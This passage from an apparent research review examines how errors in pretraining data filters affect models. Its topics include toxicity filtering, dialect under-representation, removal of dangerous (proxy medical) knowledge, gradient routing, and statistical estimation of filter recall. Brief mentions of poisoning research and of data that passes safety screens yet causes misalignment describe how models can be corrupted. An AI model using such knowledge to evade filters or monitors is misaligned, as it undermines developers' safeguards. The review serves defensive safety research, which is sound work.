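| Toxicity, threshold 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| Quality, mildest | 91% | +2.5 |
| Quality, stricter | 73% | +1.2 |
| Quality, strictest | 46% | +0.7 |

Longpre and colleagues note that the toxicity filters may have hurt performance by leaving less data, but that can't be the full explanation, because the quality filters removed at least as much text and improved the scores. The kind of text removed probably mattered too. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores were about 2.5 times as long as average and tended to have higher quality scores, so the filter was removing a lot of long, well-written prose. The experiment treated Perspective's scores as the definition of toxicity, so it is unknown how much of that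 prose people would call toxic.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, instead added toxic text. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan posts, up to 25% of the data. They trained two models of about a billion parameters each on every mixture. The models got steadily better at recognizing toxic text as the share of 4chan rose. Their general knowledge hardly changed. With equal amounts of training, accuracy on MMLU was 31.2% without 4chan, 32.8% with 20% 4chan, and 31.4% with 25%.

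Before the team tried to suppress toxicity, the models trained on more 4chan text also wrote more toxic text. The table gives the average toxicity, on a scale of 0 to 100, of the models' continuations of prompts from a dataset about minority groups. "Steering" shifts a model's internal activations away from toxicity as it writes.

| Method | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
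| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Even a perfect toxicity filter may leave a model knowing less about what toxicity is and make its toxic output harder for developers to suppress. But 4chan is an extreme source, and Li and colleagues don't recommend making it as much as 25% of the training data. Perspective also rated the models' output, so its errors affect the toxicity measurements.

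Together, the two experiments hint that toxicity filters reduce general skill mostly by mistakenly removing useful text along with the abuse. Longpre and colleagues removed whatever text a classifier flagged, and question answering got worse. General knowledge barely changed when Li and colleagues varied the toxic text but left the ordinary text alone. The evidence is only suggestive because the models, tests and sources of toxic text all differed between the experiments.

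Filtering can also affect how a model responds to harmful requests. Maini and colleagues trained one version of their 1.7-billion-parameter model only on text with a safety score of 0, the safest level. After safety training and then further training on harmless maths problems, it complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on unfiltered text. When they added versions of the less severe unsafe text rewritten to put the material in context, the rate fell to 33.6%.

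They suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. But their filter often scored safe pages too high, so the model also lost harmless text, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of losing each kind. Maini and colleagues warn that training only on safe text also risks losing factual coverage. This test measured compliance with harmful requests, so it doesn't estimate how much factual coverage was lost.

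### Dialects and minority groups

The evidence about groups of people is much stronger for data than for models. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters increase the under-representation of vulnerable groups in datasets. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that open pretraining corpora often under-represent and misrepresent African American Language, and tests 16 automated filters on examples from web pages, social media, hip hop lyrics and dialogues. Both studies measure text before any model learns from it.

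Claims about how these errors affect the trained models are mostly inferences. Stranisci and colleagues found that several systems flagged nearly all mentions of Central Americans, and wrote that this could lead to geographical biases in what models generate, but they didn't train a model to test this. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) describes under-representation in training data as the likely reason that AI systems sometimes work less well for marginalised groups. That is plausible, but a group can be under-represented because its members have written less of the public web, because a language filter mistakes their dialect for another language, or because a toxicity filter removes their writing.

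Later training is another possible cause. A shortage of the dialect in pretraining could explain the behaviour described in the title of *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). Fine-tuning on answers written in standard English could also explain it, even if the pretraining corpus contained plenty of the dialect.

Researchers could test directly whether a filter's mistakes make a model worse at African American English, and they wouldn't need a frontier model to do it. They could take the pages in the dialect that a filter deleted, have speakers of the dialect pick out the harmless ones, and train two models on equal amounts of text, one with those harmless pages and one without. If the model trained with them predicted new text in the dialect better, the filter's mistakes would be the cause of the difference. Li and colleagues trained each of their models in under 12 hours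 on 16 GPUs, or less than 200 GPU-hours, so two models of each kind would take under 800 GPU-hours. However, models this small might be a poor guide to what larger ones lose.

### When the unfiltered text won

Mistaken deletions may matter more as computing power grows, because a developer with enough of it can train on all the available text. Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. One kept only English pages, one removed repetitive pages, and one removed pages with too few common English words. The other two copied the filtering behind the RefinedWeb and DCLM corpora, which left 13% and 2.1% of the text, respectively. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text many times, and measured how well the models predicted cleaner web pages and educational writing.

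The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when training used little compute and the best when it used enough. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions, while the smallest, with 15 million, showed no sign of ever doing so. Larger models even learned something from pages whose words had been shuffled. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" and "Paris" on the same page, and that is also why counting documents that mention both works as well as it does.

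The samples were tiny by current standards. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so the models trained on them saw the same text repeatedly. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb's filters, using samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Models trained on the unfiltered text could still do better, but for a model with a billion parameters this took about ten passes over the largest sample, compared with one over the smallest.

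From this trend, they estimate that all 240 trillion tokens of their crawl would overtake the RefinedWeb version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, around 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest training runs. The estimate extends the trend to a pool 24,000 times as large as any they tested. They expect filtering to remain important for developers who are short of computing power.

The five filters selected for language, form and quality, and none targeted toxicity or dangerous knowledge. The result suggests that as compute grows, a quality filter's false positives do more harm and the junk it misses does less. That second effect is less reassuring for a safety filter, because a model that can learn from badly garbled pages can probably also learn from hazardous pages the filter misses.

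## What filter errors do to the removal of dangerous knowledge

A filter can delete most of the text on a dangerous subject and still fail, because the model may learn the subject from the documents the filter missed. This is hard to test with real weapons knowledge. Researchers can train many versions of a model only if it is small, and small models know little about weapons even without a filter. So researchers often remove a harmless subject instead and measure how much of it the model still learns.

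In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medicine out of training data while trying to keep biology, which overlaps with it. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared two ways of filtering.

### Deleting documents or single tokens

A document filter deletes whole pages, while a token filter deletes single words or pieces of words. A token filter could remove the sentence on food poisoning from an article about cheese and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford tried two versions of token filtering. With masking, the model could read the medical tokens as context but didn't learn to predict them. With removal, a blank marker also replaced each medical token.

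Researchers compared how well the models predicted medical papers, then estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match them. The largest model with a document filter had used about 30 times that much compute, and the one with token removal had used more than 7,000 times that much.

These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes, because compute under this training recipe grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. No model in the series is that small, so the 7,000 apparently comes from extending a trend line and is less certain than the 30.

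The models' answers differed too. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model named the right bacterium and gave contaminated food as the source. The document-filtered model also gave food as the source, but listed *Salmonella* and other wrong causes. The model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

### Why the classifier with the higher F1 was the worse filter

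Both filters used classifiers built on the same small language model. The token classifier had an F1 of 0.894 on test pages, and the document classifier had 0.941. These scores aren't directly comparable because they come from different tasks and different labels. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the documents. For the tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal activity into features with recognisable meanings. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated one.

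A classifier can label every document correctly and still be a poor filter. Suppose one page has 500 medical tokens out of 1,000 and another has 100 out of 1,000. The classifier correctly labels the first page medical and the second non-medical, so its F1 over documents is 1. Deleting the first page removes 500 harmless tokens along with the 500 medical ones, and leaves the second page's 100 medical tokens in the data. Counted in tokens, precision is 50%, recall is 83% and F1 is about 0.63.

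In the experiment, the document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, and only about half of the tokens in them were medical. Across the corpus, 37% of documents were more than one-tenth medical, so at least 19% of all documents were above that level and still passed the filter.

A different threshold wouldn't have closed the gap. Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Whenever the two kinds of filter did equal damage to medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to biology.

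*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found a smaller advantage for token filtering. It measured how much further training on medical papers a filtered model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered one. A model with about a billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering. At these settings, the token filter also did more damage to the model's performance on biology and general text, so the comparison doesn't show how the two methods differ when they do equal damage.

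Either amount is tiny, since 100,000 tokens is about the length of a novel. But O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still had less proxy knowledge than an unfiltered one after about 300 million tokens of such training. The test may explain part of the difference, because a model can probably learn the style of medical papers quickly, and predict them better, without learning much medicine.

### What happens when the labels get worse

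Even the best token classifier disagreed with 11% of the test labels. To test the effect of further errors, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped a share of the classifier's labels between medical and harmless, in both directions, before filtering. Small increases in the error rate weakened the filter sharply, though further increases made less difference once the rate was high.

Arithmetic explains at least part of this pattern. If the classifier misses 10% of medical tokens, flipping 5% of its labels raises that share to 14%, so the model trains on 40% more medical text. Raising the share of flipped labels from 45% to 50% would increase the medical text by less than 10%.

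Starting a filter late also lets medical text through. In the same series of experiments, a filter that started 40% of the way through training was about a tenth as effective as one that ran from the beginning.

A developer who can't improve a classifier can lower its threshold instead. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 tokens are medical. One threshold deletes 200 tokens, 178 of them medical, which leaves 22 medical tokens among the remaining 800 (2.8%). A lower threshold deletes 500 tokens, 198 of them medical, which leaves 2 among the remaining 500 (0.4%). The lower threshold reduces the medical share by a factor of about seven, but it deletes 302 harmless tokens instead of 22.

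Rathi and Radford found that as models grew, aggressive filtering gave a better balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge. They attribute this to large models learning efficiently enough to pick up other subjects from whatever text remains. The models still did worse on those subjects than models trained with a milder filter.

They conclude that even a bad classifier can make a good filter if the developer has enough compute. This experiment supports that conclusion only indirectly, because it varied the threshold of their best classifier. A worse classifier would have to delete more harmless text to reach the same recall, and if it gave some medical text its lowest scores, no practical threshold would catch that text. When they compared classifiers of different quality, each set to remove 20% of tokens, the better classifiers made better filters.

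Their last tests concerned the labels used to train the classifier. In one, Claude labelled whole documents or sentences, and every token inherited that label. Token classifiers trained this way were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels, but the filters built from them improved less as the models grew.

In the other, a weak classifier built on a 13-million-parameter model labelled half the training data, and a stronger classifier was trained on those labels. The stronger classifier was more accurate than the weak one on tokens but consistently less accurate on documents. One possible reason is that the labelled half contained about four million tokens but only 64,000 documents, so the weak classifier's mistakes had more chance to average out over tokens.

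### Random errors and clustered errors

Real classifiers make mistakes in clusters, so random flips are a convenient but imperfect way to imitate their errors. A classifier may miss a whole topic that was absent from its training examples, or most of the hazardous text in a language it handles badly. One that learned from scientific papers may miss dangerous advice in forum posts. Wrong deletions can cluster too, as when the classifier from SafeLM repeatedly gave its highest harm score to web-address records and source code.

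Suppose a dangerous subject has 100 topics with 1,000 documents each, and two filters each miss 10% of the documents:

| | Random misses | Clustered misses |
|---|---|---|
| Topics with no documents left | 0 | 90 |
| Topics with 100 documents left | 100 | 0 |
| Topics with all 1,000 documents left | 0 | 10 |

Suppose two filters each have 90% recall across 100 dangerous topics. The first misses documents at random, while the second removes nearly everything on 90 topics and nothing on the other ten. If a model's accuracy falls by 10 percentage points for every tenfold cut in documents, as Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest for trivia questions, the first filter lowers accuracy by 10 points on every topic. The second might well look better on a test that averages over all the topics. But if one of the ten topics it missed is a complete method for making a pathogen more dangerous, it has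 failed at its main job.

The difference is even larger for token filters. If a filter misses each token independently with a probability of 14%, a ten-token instruction survives intact about three times in a billion, but if the classifier doesn't recognise the topic at all, it survives intact every time.

The random flips therefore measure how sensitive filtering is to scattered noise, not how much harm a blind spot does. The test with a weak labelling classifier is more realistic in this respect, because a small model's mistakes follow patterns, but it reports only the classifiers' average accuracy. Glarou and Jaggi list missed subdomains among the questions their experiments leave open. A direct test would be to remove every example of one branch of medicine, such as infectious disease, from the classifier's training data, and then question the filtered model on that branch alone.

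Overall recall has the same weakness when a developer uses it to judge a real filter. A filter with 98% recall might miss 2% of the dangerous documents on every topic, or all of those on the most dangerous topic. Developers need to measure recall separately for each topic, genre and language, even though these figures will be less precise because each is based on fewer examples.

### What wrong deletions cost

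Text that a filter misses tends to harm the removal itself more than text it wrongly deletes. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests both errors in fine-tuning and scores how far unwanted behaviour leaks into a model's answers. Misses raised the average score at every error rate tested, while wrong removals changed it comparatively little. For dangerous medical advice, the highest rate of misses raised the score by 43 points, and the same rate of wrong removals lowered it by 9. The experiment kept the amount of training data constant, so it provides little evidence about the value of the deleted text.

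In pretraining, that damage is mostly to knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter removed 20% of all tokens. The models became slightly better at predicting general web pages, presumably because more of their training went to such pages, but worse at biology questions. The general test pages had all passed the same classifier, so the test left out the kind of harmless page that the filter tends to delete by mistake.

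*Beyond Data Filtering* describes a similar pattern with Wikipedia. One filter removed only the articles labelled as biology, and a stricter one also removed those labelled as medicine, chemistry or the environment. Models trained with either filter predicted articles on culture, history and geography better than an unfiltered model did. The stricter filter removed more of the model's knowledge of biology, but also much more of its knowledge of the neighbouring sciences.

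The acceptable number of wrong deletions therefore depends on which documents the filter deletes. Most of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist deleted were harmless, but general test scores fell little. The same number of deletions would do much more damage if they removed most of the text on vaccine development.

Filtering can also affect whether a developer can teach the model to refuse questions on the removed subject. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Toxicity filtering had made models worse at recognising toxic text, but a missing subject may be easier to recognise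 because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

### Unsafe images without labelled unsafe training data

A model can also produce unsafe material when its training data contains none that a filter can find. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe images, such as pictures of violence or nudity. They then gave each version 10,000 prompts, of which 9,000 tried to draw out unsafe images. A classifier called LlavaGuard labelled the training images and judged the results:

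| Training images | Number of images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% labelled unsafe | 8.64 million | 26.4% |
| 1.2% labelled unsafe | 7.94 million | 20.6% |
| None labelled unsafe by LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | 16.6% |
| None labelled unsafe by any of four classifiers | 6.69 million | 13.6% |
| Real web images, none labelled unsafe by LlavaGuard | 1.49 million | 23.1% |

On ordinary prompts, only about 1% of the images were unsafe, whatever the training data.

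Unsafe training images that LlavaGuard missed seem to explain little of the 16.6%. When Friedrich and colleagues trained on images that all four classifiers rated safe, unsafe output fell by only three percentage points, even though the stricter filter discarded another 14.7% of the images. They also found that a majority of the other three classifiers flagged just 1.0% of the images LlavaGuard had passed, which they consider far too few to explain the result.

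The paper's own figures suggest that the missed images mattered somewhat. Raising the labelled share from 0 to 1.2% added about four percentage points of unsafe output, so a hidden 1% could plausibly add about three. The stricter filter removed about that much, which leaves 13.6% to explain. A blind spot in LlavaGuard is an unlikely cause, because LlavaGuard also classified the outputs and evidently flagged those images as unsafe.

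Friedrich and colleagues think the generator can assemble unsafe pictures from parts that are individually safe. The component that interprets the prompts, which was trained earlier and without the filter, also plays a role. Unsafe output fell to 9.6% when this component was replaced with a version that other researchers had retrained for safety. The higher figure for real web images is harder to interpret, since that collection was also much smaller and LlavaGuard may have missed a different share of it.

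A language model may have more difficulty assembling a technical method from harmless parts. O'Brien and colleagues' small filtered models scored close to guessing on one of two tests of proxy biology, so they showed no comparable remaining knowledge on that test. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing steps from textbooks, and better labels wouldn't prevent that. Filtering for one kind of content also can't rule out other problems. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

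### Training methods that tolerate missing labels

A developer can try to control where in the network a model stores what it learns from dangerous text, instead of deleting the text. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced this approach. Training normally adjusts all of a network's parameters after each batch of text. With gradient routing, text labelled as dangerous adjusts only a reserved part of the network, which the developer deletes after training.

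The method can tolerate missing labels because the reserved part of the model becomes specialised. Once that part does most of the predicting for dangerous text, unlabelled text of the same kind mainly adjusts that part too. The original experiments used a 28-million-parameter model and children's stories, and the method did especially well when only some of the data had labels. However, it also made the model worse at what it was meant to keep, and data filtering remained the most resistant to retraining.

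*Beyond Data Filtering* presents a refined version and measures how much knowledge leaks into the rest of the network. The test removed Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.7%. A plain filter could miss only about one Spanish token in 750 to let through as little. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

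Spanish is easy to tell from English, which probably helps. The Wikipedia experiment was more realistic because it used Wikipedia's own topic labels, including their natural errors. The new method removed more biology than either filter at any given level of general knowledge. The model needed about 5% to 6% more compute to learn other subjects equally well.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each dangerous subject a separate removable module. They trained 800-million-parameter models on general text with small amounts of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. In one test, half of the data had no labels. The filtered model then knew as much about the removed subjects as an unfiltered model did 85% of the way through its training, so missing half of the relevant text undid most of the filter's effect.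 The modular model retained less, but still knew as much as an unfiltered model did 60% of the way through.

These experiments with missing labels mostly don't show what happens when the misses are clustered. The unlabelled Spanish stories resembled the labelled ones, so the reserved part could learn to handle both. If a classifier never labels any text on a topic, the reserved part may have little to generalize from. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports encouraging results against systematic blind spots that made filtering fail, but in reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, not pretraining.

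A related method works on finished models, so the developer doesn't have to repeat pretraining. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, add new components to a model, train them to take over its hazardous knowledge, and then remove them. In a 35-billion-parameter model, this lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 48.4 points and changed MMLU accuracy by less than three. After further ordinary training on 250 million tokens, accuracy on the biology questions rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, compared with a rise from 44.1% to 78.3% for the best competing method. The method still needs a collection of hazardous text to define what to remove, so topics missing from that collection could stay in the model.

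Glarou and Jaggi's own method depends more on correct labels. It removes medical documents from pretraining, then regularly trains the model to predict a subset of them badly. After this training, their billion-parameter model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with the unfiltered one, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. But if the classifier wrongly selects a biology page for this treatment, the model misses the page and also learns to do worse on similar text.

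### Does filtering get stronger or weaker as models grow?

The direct measurements so far suggest that filtering has a stronger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford found that the compute slowdown on medicine increased with model size, up to 1.8 billion parameters, whether they filtered documents or tokens. Roland and colleagues found the same trend from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They suggest that a small model improves on virology text mostly by learning general English, which a filter doesn't affect, while a larger model's progress depends more on learning virology itself.

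The opposing argument is that larger models learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if a sufficiently capable model can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few it finds with a search tool. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites research on data poisoning in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same holds for missed documents, larger models need more accurate classifiers. For example, if 100 missed documents are enough to teach a method, a classifier must miss fewer than 1% of the documents on that method when the corpus contains 10,000 of them, and fewer than 0.01% when it contains a million.

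The comparison with poisoning is limited because an attacker writes poisoned documents to teach one specific behaviour, whereas missed web pages may be vague, repetitive or wrong. But Glarou and Jaggi's results give some reason for caution. As their models grew from 113 million to about a billion parameters, the medical text needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, from 130,000 to 100,000 tokens, even though the larger model had trained on about nine times as much text.

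The two views partly concern different quantities. A slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, and it can grow even as both models learn more medicine. The risk of misuse depends on how much the filtered model knows. If document filtering slowed a frontier model by a factor of 30, the model would still know as much about the subject as an unfiltered one trained with a thirtieth of the compute, which could be a lot.

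Researchers could investigate the dispute more directly by training models of several sizes on filtered text and adding back some of the deleted documents. They would add the same number of documents at every size in one series, and the same share in another. If larger models learned more from the same number of documents, developers would need lower miss rates as their models and corpora grew.

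## How to measure and correct the errors in a full corpus

Whatever miss rate a developer accepts, someone has to measure the actual rate on the corpus the filter ran on. Precision is easy to estimate because reviewers only need to label a random sample of the flagged documents. Recall is much harder to estimate because it depends on how many hazardous documents the filter kept.

### When a sample contains no hazardous documents

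Suppose a filter flags 2 million documents and passes 400 million. Reviewers label 500 of the flagged documents and find that 150 are hazardous, so precision is about 30% and the filter caught about 600,000 hazardous documents. The reviewers then read 3,000 random documents that the filter passed and find none that are hazardous.

That doesn't mean the filter missed nothing. If a share p of the passed documents is hazardous, the chance of finding none in 3,000 is

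(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This chance is 5% when p is 0.1%, so the reviewers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.1%. If a sample of n documents contains no hazards, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. In this corpus, 0.1% is 400,000 documents, so the filter's recall could be from 60% to 100%.

Lowering the bound from 400,000 documents to 4,000 would take 300,000 labels, or two and a half years of full-time reading at a minute each. The bound assumes that reviewers recognise every hazardous document they read. If they miss one in five, the bound of 400,000 rises to 500,000.

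The reviewers should draw their sample from the text the model will train on, including any repeated copies. Minder and colleagues' corpus, for example, contains two to seven copies of some documents because its source repeated them to increase the share of high-quality text. A hazardous document that the filter missed could be one of these repeated documents.

### Sampling within score bands

Reviewers can learn more from the same 3,000 labels by reading extra documents that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more common. They divide the passed documents into bands by score, label some from each band, and multiply each band's hazardous share by its size:

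| Score | Documents | Labelled | Hazardous in the sample | Estimated hazardous documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher (flagged) | 2 million | 500 | 150 | 600,000 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 2 million | 1,000 | 50 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 8 million | 1,000 | 10 | 80,000 |
| Below 0.01 | 390 million | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The filter missed an estimated 180,000 documents, so its recall is about 600,000 / 780,000, or 77%. A plain random sample of 3,000 passed documents would contain one or two of those 180,000 on average, and about a quarter of such samples would contain none. If the lowest band is free of hazards, sampling by band cuts the standard error of the estimate from about 155,000 documents to 29,000.

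The estimate is least certain in the lowest band. If a sample of 1,000 documents from that band contains no hazardous ones, the true rate could still be 0.3%. That would mean 1.17 million hazardous documents and a recall of only 31%. Sampling by band gives a good estimate of the misses that scored moderately high, but a looser bound than plain sampling on the misses that scored near zero.

Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, tested sampling methods on 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. Their model had given 39 of the 223 a fraud probability below 1%. When three methods used the model's scores to choose which transactions to label, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true fraud rate in only 63% to 82% of trials, compared with 92% for uniform sampling. Wu and colleagues suspect that when a sample contains none of the low-scoring frauds,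 the estimate is too low and the interval too narrow.

A standard formula shows how to divide the labels between bands. The most precise estimate comes from making the number of labels in each band proportional to

documents in the band × √(p × (1 − p))

where p is the band's hazardous share. Even if only 1 in 100,000 documents in the lowest band were hazardous, that band should get half of the 3,000 labels because it's so large.

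Nobody knows these shares in advance. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommend labelling a few documents in every band first and using the results to decide how many more to label in each. They tried this on 1.7 million news comments, about 6% of them toxic, after removing those that contained any of ten keywords. The best designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling. A poor classifier makes the bands less useful but doesn't bias the estimate, because people decide which comments are toxic.

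The weights can be awkwardly large. One hazardous document found in the lowest band of the example would count as 390,000. *Agile Modeling* (2023), which describes a tool for building image classifiers, mentions such extreme weights as a drawback and uses unweighted samples from score bands instead. Unweighted samples are reasonable for comparing two classifiers on the same images, but they don't give an estimate of recall in the whole collection.

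### Correcting a flag rate for known errors

Sometimes a developer knows a classifier's error rates and wants to work out how much hazardous text a corpus contains. The formula for a filter's removal rate also works for its flag rate. Solving it for the base rate, here called the true share, gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true share = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

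If a classifier with 90% recall and a 4% false positive rate flags 5% of a corpus, the true share of positives is (0.05 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04), or about 1.2%, and more than three-quarters of the flags are wrong.

The corrected share is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If that rate were 3.5% instead of 4%, the corrected share would be 1.7%, and if it were 4.5%, the share would be 0.6%. A test on 1,000 harmless documents can't distinguish between these rates, since its 95% margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes an East African study in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but the false positive rate came from only 32 uninfected people, and the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the corrected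 estimate itself.

The correction is often useless for a class as rare as weapons knowledge. If 0.1% of documents are hazardous and the false positive rate is about 1%, a developer would have to know the false positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. Estimating it from 10,000 labelled harmless documents would give a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, as large as the share of hazardous documents the developer wants to estimate.

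The formula can also give a negative share when the flag rate is lower than the assumed false positive rate. A classifier that flags nothing is a particularly bad case. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of output from AI agents that handle transactions, in which a language model judge found no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23, which no correction to a flag rate of zero could have recovered.

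Error rates measured on one kind of text may be wrong for another. Suppose 1% of comments in each of two dialects are toxic, and a filter has 90% recall in both, but its false positive rate is 4% in the first and 6% in the second. It flags 4.9% of comments in the first dialect and 6.8% in the second. A researcher who assumes a false positive rate of 4% for both would conclude that 1.0% are toxic in the first and 3.3% in the second, a difference that comes entirely from the filter's errors.

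Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem with AI judges that grade other models' exam answers. In one comparison, using a single set of error rates for both models made the less accurate one appear better. Fiedler shows that such mistakes grow as the judge gets closer to guessing.

### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference estimates a share without using recall or false positive rates. People label a random sample, the classifier scores both the sample and the whole corpus, and the estimate is

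human average in sample + λ × (average score in corpus − average score in sample)

In the basic version, λ is 1. Suppose people find that 0.4% of a sample of 5,000 documents are hazardous. The average score is 1.7% in that sample and 1.8% in the whole corpus, so the sample seems to contain slightly less suspicious text than the corpus. The estimate is 0.4% + 1.8% − 1.7%, or 0.5%. The scores are far too high, but the same error appears in both averages and mostly cancels.

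If the scores follow the human labels closely, the estimate is more precise than one from the human labels alone. If they don't, a smaller λ reduces the scores' influence, and setting λ to 0 leaves only the average of the human labels.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples, the basic version is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the classifier is perfect. The paper also compares the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, with human labels for a tenth of the data. The 90% confidence intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with a well-chosen λ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen.

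Hazardous documents are much rarer than anything in those tests, where the simulated shares started at 10%. In the example, the human average depends on only 20 hazardous documents. The scores reduce the uncertainty from those that scored high, but a hazardous document that scored 0.01 adds almost as much uncertainty as it would without a classifier.

Sampling by score band can help here too. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) apply the correction separately within each band and weight the results by the bands' sizes. They show that in large samples this is at least as precise as applying a single correction to all the data. A developer can also choose a different λ for each band, which is useful if the scores are informative near the threshold but meaningless near zero.

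### Recalibrating the scores

Prediction-powered inference corrects an estimate for the whole corpus but doesn't change the scores of individual documents. To use a threshold based on the relative harm of false positives and false negatives, a developer needs to correct those scores. The three common methods all learn a function that maps old scores to new ones, using labelled documents that the classifier didn't train on.

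Temperature scaling and Platt scaling are easiest to compare in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

temperature scaling: new log-odds = old log-odds / T

Platt scaling: new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Temperature scaling fits one number, T. Setting T to 2 changes a score of 0.99 to 0.91 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, which makes an overconfident classifier less extreme. When Guo and colleagues tested recalibration methods on neural networks in 2017, temperature scaling was often the most effective. But it can't fix a base-rate shift, which requires adding a constant to the log-odds. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents and run on a corpus where 1 in 1,000 is hazardous, the constant is ln(1/999), or about −6.9. Platt scaling can learn this constant as its parameter b.

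Some software applies Platt's formula to the scores instead of their log-odds, which works badly in this situation. In the same corpus, scores of 0.999 and 0.9999 mean probabilities of about 50% and 91%, and a smooth function of the score can't give such close scores such different probabilities. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) tested classifiers trained with some examples of the common class removed. Applying the formula to the scores severely underestimated the probabilities of the most likely positives, and switching to log-odds largely fixed the problem. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, notes that the widely used scikit-learn library applies the formula to probabilities, so developers should check which version they have.

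Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises, without assuming any particular formula. If the hazardous shares in four successive groups of equal size are 1%, 4%, 3% and 10%, it merges the middle two and gives both 3.5%. With plenty of labels it can correct distortions that Platt scaling can't, but *Labels in Extremes* (2024) warns that it overfits small samples and describes Platt scaling, which fits only two numbers, as more suitable when data are scarce. If the 2,000 lowest-scoring documents in the labelled sample are all harmless, isotonic regression gives every document in that range a probability of exactly zero, and a developer who took that literally would keep them all, however much harm a missed hazardous document might do.

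Every method works poorly when the labelled sample contains few positives. With ten hazardous documents, even the overall level of the new scores is uncertain by nearly a factor of two. Oversampling by score helps without distorting the result, because reading more documents that scored 0.3 doesn't change what share of them is hazardous. Adding hazardous documents from elsewhere raises that share and makes the new scores too high.

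A calibration function learned on one source can fail on another. Liu and colleagues tested this with guard models by fitting the temperature on one set of prompts and using it on the others. Llama Guard's expected calibration error fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on the set used for fitting, but only from 68.1% to 66.7% on HarmBench. For replies, MD-Judge's average calibration error rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. A data filter would need new labels whenever the corpus gained a major source.

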